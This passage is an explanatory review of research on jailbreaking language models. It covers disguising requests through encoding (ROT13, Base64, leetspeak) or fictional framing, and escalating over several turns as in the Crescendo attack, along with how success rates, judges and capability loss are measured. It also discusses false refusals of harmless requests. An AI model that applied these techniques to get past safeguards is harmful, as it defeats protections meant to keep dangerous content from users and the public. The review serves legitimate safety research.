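# Combining disguised prompts with multi-turn escalation in attacks on language models

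## Refusal training, disguised requests and multi-turn conversations

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model whose developers have trained it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the user and works through the messages they send.

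Attackers who expect a refusal may avoid asking directly. Some disguise the request within a single message by encoding it or putting it in a story. Others start with something harmless and work towards the request over several turns. An attacker can also combine the two methods.

How well this works depends a lot on the model. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tried widely accessible jailbreaks on leading models, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Some models resisted the families of jailbreak tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities. This fits the more general conclusion of the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that technical safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities but have significant limitations.

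### How a model learns to refuse

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of raw internet text. It picks up a wide range of abilities this way, including some its developers would rather it did not use. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of prompts paired with example answers. The model is taught to refuse at this stage by including harmful prompts whose example answers are refusals.

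*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the objective that this stage minimises:

L(θ) = −E [ Σᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th token of the model's answer, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The average covers ordinary and refusal examples together. The formula has no term for harm. The model learns to imitate refusals as it does any other answer, and it has to learn from the examples which prompts call for one.

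Refusal training does not need many examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier experiments in which a training set with around 5% refusals was often enough for safe responses to around 95% of harmful prompts. This is a strong result, but the remaining 5% matters more than its size suggests when an attacker can choose the wording.

Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. In the version NIST describes, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

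The responses that developers reward at this stage affect how a model handles disguised requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully with a prompt or to refuse outright. They put one technical question to o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, in two wordings. It fully answered the neutral wording and flatly refused the more openly malicious one, though both asked for exactly the same information. So o3 was responding to the prompt's apparent intent, which a disguise alters.

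OpenAI's remedy, used in GPT-5, was to score the answer rather than the request. The reward for a safety-related prompt became r = h · s, where h measures how helpful the answer is and s how safe it is, each between 0 and 1. An answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, but one that declines the dangerous part and offers something useful can still score well.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a controlled comparison, the new training made answers safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. The developer was evaluating its own models and used another model to grade the answers. The prompts also came from everyday use rather than a purpose-built set of attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

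The uniformity of refusals is another reason to suspect that refusal is a shallow habit. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a 2026 paper on how models retain safety behaviour, notes that refusals follow a formula of an apology and then a statement that the model cannot help. Training therefore maps a huge variety of inputs to almost the same output. The paper raises the possibility that such behaviour is easy to learn and just as easy to overwrite, though it is about later fine-tuning, not clever prompts.

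Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied false refusals, in which a safety-trained model declines a harmless request. Such a model may refuse to answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because of the word "shoot". They split the refusals in the training data into the stock refusal sentence and the explanation, and found that the stock sentence encouraged models to rely on superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Hiding risky-looking words might therefore prevent a necessary refusal. This is a guess and not one of their findings, but it is a reasonable starting point.

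*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify the safety decision, and a method that learns from preferences between answers. The researchers wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected with small edits, but no method achieved all three goals in their tests on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

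### Encoding and framing

A disguise is any change to a single message that hides or excuses what it asks for but leaves the harmful content at stake the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the attack (the means of bringing about a harm) and the hazard (the harm that might result). Testers can therefore vary the disguise and the hazard independently.

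Encoding disguises a prompt by changing its characters, so the model must decode the text. A simple example is ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z, and leaves spaces and punctuation alone. "The library opens at nine" becomes "Gur yvoenel bcraf ng avar". Since the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 again restores the original. ROT13 has no key and provides no real secrecy. In the 1980s, people used it on internet discussion groups to hide the punchlines of jokes.

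Leetspeak disguises text less than ROT13 does. It replaces letters with digits or symbols that look like them, so "library" might become "l1br4ry", which a person can read at a glance, unlike the ROT13 version, "yvoenel". Encodings vary in how much they hide, but an attacker can only use one that the model can decode, since a message the model cannot understand won't get a useful answer even if it avoids a refusal.

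Framing disguises a request by changing its apparent purpose while leaving the text readable. The common forms are role-play, where the user asks the model to answer as a character, and fiction, where the user asks for the content as part of a story. In the library example, a visitor could ask for the opening time directly, or could ask for a short scene in which a librarian tells a visitor when the doors open. The second request is in plain English and would get the same information, but it looks like a request for creative writing.

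NIST also puts these techniques in different classes because it thinks they exploit different weaknesses. It groups role-play with attacks that make following instructions conflict with the model's safety goals. It groups ROT13 and leetspeak with inputs that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover. These classes don't exactly match the distinction between encoding and framing. For example, NIST puts translation into a less common language in the same class as the ciphers, although anyone who speaks the language can read the message.

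### What a conversation adds

With a single message, the model has only that message to go on (plus any standing instructions from the operator, known as the system prompt). In a conversation it also has everything that came before. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, have a compact way to write this down. At turn t the user sends a message q_t, and the model M gives the response

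r_t = M(q_t | H_(t−1)).

The bar means "given", and H_(t−1) is the history, that is, all the pairs of message and response from earlier turns. The new pair then joins the history:

H_t = H_(t−1) ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}.

In this notation, the history H₀ is empty before the first message. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme, but H₀ includes the system prompt if there is one.

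Suppose q₁ is "When does the library open?" and r₁ is "At nine." The user then asks q₂, "And on Sundays?", which can't be understood by itself. The model can answer it because its input includes H₁, which contains both q₁ and its own reply r₁. If r₁ had wrongly given the time as ten, the model might well have built on that mistake in its answer about Sundays.

The user writes only the messages q₁, q₂ and so on, but at each turn the model also reads its own earlier responses, so these influence its later answers. An attacker can in effect get the model to write some of its own future input.

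Multi-turn escalation means moving from harmless requests towards a harmful one over successive turns of a conversation. NIST credits the Crescendo attack with introducing the idea of an adaptive attack over many turns, built from prompts that seem benign. Zhang and colleagues note that the intermediate answers need not be harmful, and the aim may become clear only after several turns.

A conversation can be long without escalating, as when an attacker rewords the same forbidden request ten times. Li and colleagues distinguish attacks that build up the dialogue step by step from attacks that keep the target fixed while revising the strategy, although a single method can belong to both categories. The distinction matters for measurement because persistence alone can succeed, and crediting that success to escalation would be a mistake.

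### What counts as a success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge rules that the attack obtained the harmful content. Zhang and colleagues used 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set, so each one changes their ASR by about 0.6 percentage points. ASR counts requests rather than messages, so a request counts as a success even if nine attempts fail before the tenth works.

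The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. This is often hard to decide, because a response may decline the final request but still reveal useful information, or agree to it but provide nothing of substance. Some judges answer yes or no, while others give a score that must reach a threshold to count as a success.

The choice of judge can affect the measured ASR more than any other factor. Zhang and colleagues report that one method had an ASR of 86.8% against GPT-4o according to the method's own judge, but 17.6% when they required three judges to agree. Judges err in more than one direction, and Maple and colleagues found that model judges tend to mark safe responses as unsafe. Li and colleagues stress the difference between a judge, which scores the attack for the researchers, and a monitor, which is whatever safety mechanism the deployed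 system has.

Studies also differ in how they count the attempt budget, the number of turns, retries and restarts an attacker is allowed for each request. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on defending against multi-turn attacks, had to define the budget separately for each attack it tested. Some protocols always run three attempts, some stop at the first success, and others search until they succeed or use up their budget.

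Allowing more attempts generally makes attacks more successful, but some methods benefit more than others. Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack with its original settings, with up to 50 interactions per request, and then limited them all to at most 10, with few retries and no restarts. Against GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while another's barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. The gap between the two methods shrank from 32.5 percentage points to 7.

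An ASR also has to be compared with a baseline, because models sometimes answer harmful requests that aren't disguised. Maple and colleagues gave eight openly downloadable models the same requests with and without a jailbreak, one message at a time. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one, so the baseline was already more than half of the final rate.

The averages also hide that three of the five larger models in that test gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues cannot yet say why. The models may have failed to understand the altered requests or refused because the message looked like a jailbreak, or the judges may have been wrong. The result still means that nobody can assume a disguise helps the attacker, even in a single message.

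The effect of a disguise is even harder to predict in a multi-turn conversation. It might get a request through at the one turn where the model would otherwise have refused. It might also add nothing, because the earlier turns had already made the request look innocent, or it might ruin a promising escalation by putting a line of gibberish in the middle of a friendly chat. Testing whether and when a disguise helps requires comparing escalation with and without it, using the same judge and the same attempt budget.

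## Why disguising a request can weaken refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why a safety-trained model might still answer a disguised request. The first is competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions pulls against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can read a form of text that its safety training did not cover. Roughly, the first reason explains why framing a request differently can weaken refusal, and the second explains why encoding it can. Later experiments support parts of both explanations but also found cases that neither predicts.

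### Framing and competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims are usually compatible, but the way a request is framed can make them conflict. Suppose a model had been trained not to reveal a library's opening hours. If a visitor asks for them directly, its training favours refusing. If the visitor instead asks for a scene in which a helpful librarian answers every question, a refusal would spoil the scene. Training has also rewarded the model for following harmless-looking instructions and penalised it for refusing them, which can make it more likely to reveal the hours.

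The model also writes its reply one token at a time. Stories rarely stop partway for an apology, so once the model has begun a scene, its pre-training favours continuing over refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 when they asked plainly. It answered eight when they added style instructions that left little room for a refusal, and none when they reversed those instructions. The increase therefore depended on what the instructions asked for, not just on the extra text.

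They doubt that larger models will solve the problem, because the conflict is in the training objective. For example, the objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that GPT-4 builds on, penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original language model and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so even during safety training the model is trading safety off against other goals.

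Developers can train a model to resist a particular framing, but the model may then refuse harmless requests that use it. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused every harmful request made within a role-play. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the framing regardless of the content.

### Encoding and mismatched generalisation

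Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read ROT13 from old web pages, while almost all its examples of refusal are in ordinary language. It can then follow encoded requests without having learned that it should refuse some of them.

Under this explanation, a more capable model can be less safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to follow requests in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could follow them, and answered about a third of the harmful ones in the version Wei and colleagues tested. They predicted that later models would read more encodings, and argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 won't detect a harmful request written in it.

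This evidence was indirect, since Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or internal workings of GPT-4 and Claude. Like NIST's classes, the two explanations don't exactly match the division between framing and encoding. *Jailbroken* counts unusual output formats as mismatched generalisation, although the text stays readable, and a strange enough role-play could also fall outside the examples used in safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts excuses such as "for educational purposes" under competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and tries to refine them by considering which kinds of language each stage of training covers.

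### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

If a model's objectives compete, it might detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

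v_harm = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They measured this "harmfulness direction" at the last token of the user's request. They calculated a "refusal direction" the same way from refused and accepted requests, but measured it after the formatting markers that follow the user's text.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's hidden states could make it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell from refusals alone whether the two directions differed. They therefore also asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a harmless request the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that a model can represent the harm in a request separately from its tendency to refuse.

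They then examined successful jailbreaks. Jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness measure still indicated a harmful request. A detector built on that measure identified every successful template jailbreak on the two Llama models, but only 53.5% on Qwen2. The Llama results fit the competing objectives explanation well.

Persuasion, which rewords a request to give the model reasons to comply, produced a different result. The same detector recognised between 41.6% and 75% of the successful persuasion prompts, depending on the model, and some of the rest registered as harmless. This disguise seems to change the model's assessment of the request, which neither of the original explanations quite describes. An excuse such as "for educational purposes" might work the same way, so I would not assume that every framing leaves the assessment of harm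 unchanged.

In an earlier version of its analysis, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a similarity of only about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and concluded that refusal depends on a separate feature from harm. A more careful test showed that harmless prompts with alarming words had exaggerated the difference, because the model often refused them. Zhao and colleagues report a similarly low figure for one model, but their experiment with the added question is stronger evidence because it does not depend on that figure.

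Removing a few suspicious words doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a refusal, at least when the rest of the request is in plain English. Kim and Kim's work on false refusals had raised the possibility that hiding risky-looking words might prevent a necessary refusal. But in the more careful test, the model in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* refused 100% of harmful requests, whether or not they contained typical trigger words. The words did affect its response to harmless requests, and it refused 59% of those that sounded alarming.

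### Whether models recognise harm in encoded text

Zhao and colleagues did not test encodings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sent each set in plain text and then with letters replaced by look-alike characters, inside a prompt that told the model about the encoding.

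The study measured the "harm gap", the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The gap is zero if a model refuses every request or none.

| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap, plain → encoded (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 82 → 0 |
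| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 81 → 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 79 → 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 37 → 28 |

Encoding did not lower refusals of harmful requests, although a simple version of mismatched generalisation predicts that it would. Three models refused about as many as before, and Mistral refused far more. All four also refused more harmless requests, and Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Counting only the harmful requests would make Llama look like the safest model in the table.

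The prompt surrounding an encoded request can change how often a model refuses. When Zhang and colleagues put ordinary, unencoded text inside the same prompt, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's refusal rate hardly changed, so for Qwen the altered characters caused the change seen with encoded requests. An experiment that compares only plain and encoded requests can't separate the effect of the encoding from that of the surrounding prompt.

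Results for a second character substitution fit the original explanation better. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests in this form and Tülu 44%, both well below their plain-text rates, even though both models could read it. Mistral couldn't read it and refused everything. The effect therefore depends on both the model and the encoding. These figures count only refusals, so they don't show how often the models gave useful answers.

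Zhang and colleagues also followed Tülu through three published stages of training. Its harm gap grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points with the look-alike characters. Ordinary post-training therefore carried over to encoded requests, but their gap remained about 35 points smaller than the plain-text gap.

### What encoding costs the attacker

An attacker who uses an encoding needs the model to decode the request, not to refuse it once decoded, and then to give a competent answer. If D stands for decoding, N for not refusing and C for competence, the probability of a usable answer is

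P(usable) = P(D) × P(N | D) × P(C | D, N).

Each probability applies only to the cases that got through the previous step, so the formula holds even if the steps are not independent.

As an illustration, suppose a model decodes 90% of disguised requests, fails to refuse 10% of those it decodes, and competently answers 80% of those it doesn't refuse. The attacker then gets about 7 usable answers per 100 requests (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072). If a more obscure encoding doubles the chance of avoiding refusal to 20% but lowers the decoding rate to 40%, the attacker gets slightly fewer, about 6 per 100 (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064).

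Framing keeps the text readable, so the first factor is close to 1. This is an advantage over encoding, although an elaborate role-play may still distract the model from the task.

The 2023 experiments in *Jailbroken* show how much the first factor can matter. Wei and colleagues marked a reply "unclear" if the model had not understood the request or had answered something else. Of GPT-4's 32 replies to ROT13 requests, about 20 were unclear, 7 were refusals and 5 were answers. If every unclear reply was a decoding failure, the first factor was 12/32, or 0.38, and the second was 5/12, or 0.42, which multiply to the overall 16%. This split is rough because a model can also refuse text it hasn't decoded, as Mistral did. The 16% also leaves out the third factor, because Wei and colleagues did not score the quality of the answers.

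### Measuring the loss of capability

The third factor is hard to measure on harmful requests. A judge may not know whether dangerous instructions would work, and researchers often have no version of the model without safety training to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by training or instructing models to refuse harmless maths and biology questions. They then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked those answers against the known solutions.

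They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered. Refusals don't affect JailUtil, so it closely matches the third factor.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight types of attack and found that the loss of accuracy varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems. Under an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, its accuracy fell by about 91%, so it solved fewer than one problem in ten. The largest loss in the study was 92%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, so safety training itself does not cause the loss. The study also found no clear relationship between how often an attack got an answer and how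 good the answers were.

An artificial refusal to do maths may not behave like a real one, so the researchers also rewrote maths problems to mention bombs and other alarming subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these without extra training. As a control, the researchers rewrote the problems with unicorns and other unusual but harmless subjects, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form. Jailbreaks still lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

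The tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the much smaller versions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite trend in Claude models. The Anthropic team tested 28 jailbreaks on five models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and most came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. The questions came from five multiple-choice science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak and benchmark, the team tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score.

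On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The difference between the models is smaller in points because Opus started from a higher accuracy.

I think the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses when a second model rewrote the request, but none of the jailbreaks in the Claude study needed a language model to construct them. Most were ciphers, which a stronger model can decode more often. Nikolić and colleagues also compared model sizes within one Llama generation, while the Claude study compared successive generations and included extra reasoning.

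The two taxes also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all questions, including any that the model failed to decode or refused by mistake, so their figure mixes the third factor with the first, and possibly with some false refusals. A model can also gain a few points by guessing on multiple-choice questions.

As a rough illustration, suppose the remaining accuracy is the chance that a model both decodes the request and answers it competently, and the chance of avoiding refusal stays at 0.1. The attack's chance of success would be 0.669 × 0.1 = 0.067 on Haiku 4.5 and 0.923 × 0.1 = 0.092 on Opus 4.6. The stronger model is more useful to the attacker if it refuses no more often than the weaker one, but halving its chance of failing to refuse would more than cancel the difference.

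Across all the models, the average performance loss from jailbreaking was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce performance more (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). In a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had to act as an agent, and the average loss was 40%. Good multiple-choice results therefore may not carry over to longer tasks.

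Zhu and colleagues also report that one attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers with very little loss of capability. They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful, which seems right for the strongest models. However, they tested only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Most of the jailbreaks also fail against current classifiers, so they are not effective attacks even if they reduce capability only slightly.

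### Stronger models and encoded requests

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, usually decode better than ordinary chat models. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,358 decoding problems, made by encoding 262 harmless texts with nine ciphers. Each problem came with three worked examples, and an answer counted only if every character was right.

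On ROT13, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 decoded 32% of the texts and its reasoning counterpart, R1, decoded 73%. GPT-4o decoded 38% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 decoded 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did best, at 83%. Li and colleagues say that reasoning models generally did better on all the ciphers, but in their own results for text written backwards, V3 decoded 28% and R1 only 11%.

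Exact matching is a strict standard, since a person or a model can usually understand a sentence with one wrong letter. These models are also old now. The newer Claude results fit the general trend. In a sample of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that successful decoding correlated with correct answers (0.79). They also cite *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025), which found that models struggle to write out their reasoning in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately.

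Better decoding helps the attacker because the model is more likely to understand the disguised request. It could also make the model more likely to refuse, because a model that has fully decoded a request has a better chance of recognising the harm. There is little evidence on this. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) reports that o1 resisted its encoded requests better than other models did, but the attack still succeeded in about 46% of cases. That figure doesn't separate failures to decode from refusals, so it can't show how often o1 failed to refuse requests it had decoded.

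In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B kept a harm gap of 61 points with one encoding and 77 with another, so even a small chat model can often tell harmful encoded requests from harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size and behaves similarly on plain text, had gaps of 0 and 18, so general ability alone does not seem to explain the difference. Some developers now train models to reason about whether a request is safe before they answer, which might help.

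Testers can't easily check whether a reasoning model has recognised the harm in a request. *HauntAttack* (2025) points out that when a model hides its reasoning, they can't tell whether it considered the request and rejected it or skipped the reasoning. Testers could learn more by asking the model to decode harmless text in the same encoding and by sending matched harmless requests alongside the harmful ones. If the model decodes the text accurately, answers the harmless requests and refuses the harmful ones, it has probably recognised the harm.

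## Why spreading a request over several turns can weaken refusal

Researchers have proposed three reasons why spreading a request over several turns can weaken refusal: no single message shows the whole aim, the model builds on its own earlier answers, and the attacker can learn from refusals. The evidence is better for some of these reasons than for others, and experiments differ on how much of a long conversation an attack needs.

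### Crescendo

Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described the best-known form of multi-turn escalation in 2024 and called it Crescendo. The attacker starts with a harmless question on a related subject, then asks for slightly more in each message, often by referring to what the model has just written. Every message is in ordinary language.

In *Crescendo*, a later account of the work, Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested an automated version of the attack on 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on 49 against GPT-4 and all 50 against Gemini Pro, both of which are now old models. The average success rates were lower, at 56.2% and 82.6%, which suggests that repeated runs contributed to the high counts.

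Russinovich and Salem compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern well, but it doesn't explain why a language model would behave that way.

### No single message shows the whole aim

Suppose again that a model has learned not to reveal a library's opening hours. A visitor asks when the staff arrive, then how long they take to set up, then whether they unlock the doors straight afterwards. The visitor never asks for the opening time but can work it out from the answers.

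A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to catch a request spread over several turns. *NeuroFilter* (2026) makes the same point about probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. A probe that detects explicit jailbreaks in single messages can miss an attack in which every message looks harmless. Detection therefore depends partly on a defence's observation scope, which is how much of the conversation it checks.

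A model can miss a harmful request spread over several turns even though it reads the whole conversation at every turn. One possible reason is mismatched generalisation, since a model that has learned to refuse single requests may not apply that training to conversations.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found some support for this. They tested a Llama 3 model with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's hidden states when it starts to produce harmful content. The developers of circuit breakers had reported that unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. In the 2025 tests, automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The figures come from different studies, which used different requests and judges, so the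 exact gap means little, but it is too large to dismiss.

### The model continues from its earlier answers

Russinovich and Salem tested the effect of earlier turns by trying to get a model to write something mild, a paragraph containing a particular swear word. After three messages leading up to it, the model complied 99.9% of the time. When they left out the first message, compliance fell to 17.3%. When they kept all three but reworded the last one to ask for the word more directly, compliance fell below 1%.

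So the earlier turns mattered a lot, but they didn't make the model accept a blunt request. The last message had to rely on the conversation for its meaning. This was a single task with a fairly harmless goal, but *ALTSTEER* (2026) gives a similar result for harmful requests. Putting a harmless exchange on a related topic before an otherwise unchanged request reduced the share of requests that activated an internal refusal signal only slightly, from 93.0% to 89.5%.

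The content of the earlier answers seems to matter much more than who wrote them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation, including the model's answers, into a single user message, the model's internal representation of the final answer was nearly identical to the one in the original conversation. The foot-in-the-door comparison suggests that the model must have given the earlier answers itself, as a person feels bound by what they have already agreed to. The result fits a program that continues text better than it fits a wish to be consistent. An attacker still benefits from having the model write the answers, because otherwise the attacker would have to supply them.

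### The attacker learns from refusals

A refusal shows the attacker that an approach has failed, and sometimes why. Li and colleagues compared three versions of one automated attack in *SoK*, their August 2026 review of multi-turn jailbreaks. The first followed a fixed plan. The second chose among several plans using scores for earlier results, and the third had a language model read the whole conversation and decide what to do next. All three had the same limits on turns and retries.

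The success rate rose with each version on all four models tested. On GPT-4o it went from 54% to 64% to 82%, and on Gemini 3.1 Flash from 27% to 34% to 47%. Some of this gain may not come from feedback, because the second and third versions also had more plans to choose from.

Reacting to refusals can also make an attack less effective. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes automated attackers that respond to refusals and safety warnings by drifting towards safer questions, and so stray from their original goal.

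### Four ways to organise an attack

Li and colleagues reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and sorted them by how the attacker organises the harmful aim. The library example can illustrate all four categories:

- **Escalating a dialogue:** The visitor starts with general questions about libraries and moves gradually towards this library's hours.
- **Refining a strategy:** The visitor keeps the same goal and follows or revises a plan for reaching it, perhaps appealing to urgency after a polite question fails.
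- **Branching:** The visitor tries several versions of the conversation and uses what happens in one to decide how to continue the others.
- **Splitting across sessions:** The visitor asks in one conversation when the library closes and in another how many hours it stays open, then does the subtraction.

Many methods combine escalation with refinement. Crescendo, for example, escalates its requests and also adapts them to the model's replies. Of the 45 methods, only eight use branching and three split the aim across sessions. Li and colleagues found no implementations of these two types that suited controlled tests, so their experiments cover only escalation and refinement.

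### Longer context or better organisation

Carefully organised attacks also tend to be longer, so it's hard to tell from success rates alone whether the organisation or the length helps. Li and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The accumulation hypothesis is that a longer history weakens refusal whatever it contains. The organisation hypothesis is that how the attacker arranges the aim across the turns matters even when the length stays the same.

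They tested these with ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. The first ablation compared three approaches on 100 harmful requests: asking once, rewording the request up to ten times after refusals, and starting with safe topics and escalating within ten turns.

| Model | Asked directly | Reworded after refusals | Escalated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
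| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Rewording raised the direct rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points, while the rate under escalation was 35 to 59 points higher than under rewording. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the accumulation hypothesis.

Comparing escalation with repeated rewording is weaker evidence that the organisation of the turns matters, because the two kinds of conversation differ in more than their structure. After several rewordings, the history is full of forbidden requests and refusals, and a model that continues text may well continue refusing, whereas an escalating conversation is full of questions the model has answered. A useful extra control would be ten turns of friendly conversation on an unrelated topic, followed by the harmful request.

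The second ablation came closer to isolating the effect of message order. Before each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers put lead-in questions that had already been labeled for how malicious they were. They kept the number of turns fixed and compared questions that became steadily more malicious, questions that stayed mild, and questions in random order.

| Model | Steadily rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
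|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues write that the rising order did best on every model, but in their results it tied on three of the seven. It clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama 3. On Qwen2, ChatGLM and Gemma, it led the next-best order by only two to four requests out of 50.

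On the two Vicuna models, asking questions in a random order worked very badly, but mild questions worked just as well as questions that grew more malicious. Avoiding alarming questions early in the conversation may have been enough for these models, even without step-by-step escalation. The same researchers also varied how quickly the questions became more malicious, and found that no single pace was best for every model.

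A third ablation used a different attack on three models. Removing the chain of reasoning that led up to the harmful request substantially lowered the attack's success rate. Adding more routes to the same request raised the success rate, but the gains levelled off, as would also happen if the extra routes were just extra attempts.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that length alone explains multi-turn jailbreaks. Li and colleagues conclude only that their results are consistent with organisation also contributing. How much it contributes seems to depend on the model.

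### How much of the history an attack still needs

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested whether the early messages in successful attacks were necessary. They deleted messages from the start of a conversation and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new one. The target model wrote new answers each time.

Let v_j be the judge's score at turn j of the original attack, and let ṽ_(j,k) be the score after replaying only the last k attacker messages up to that turn. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score:

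H_eff = min { k : ṽ_(j,k) ≥ v_j − ε }

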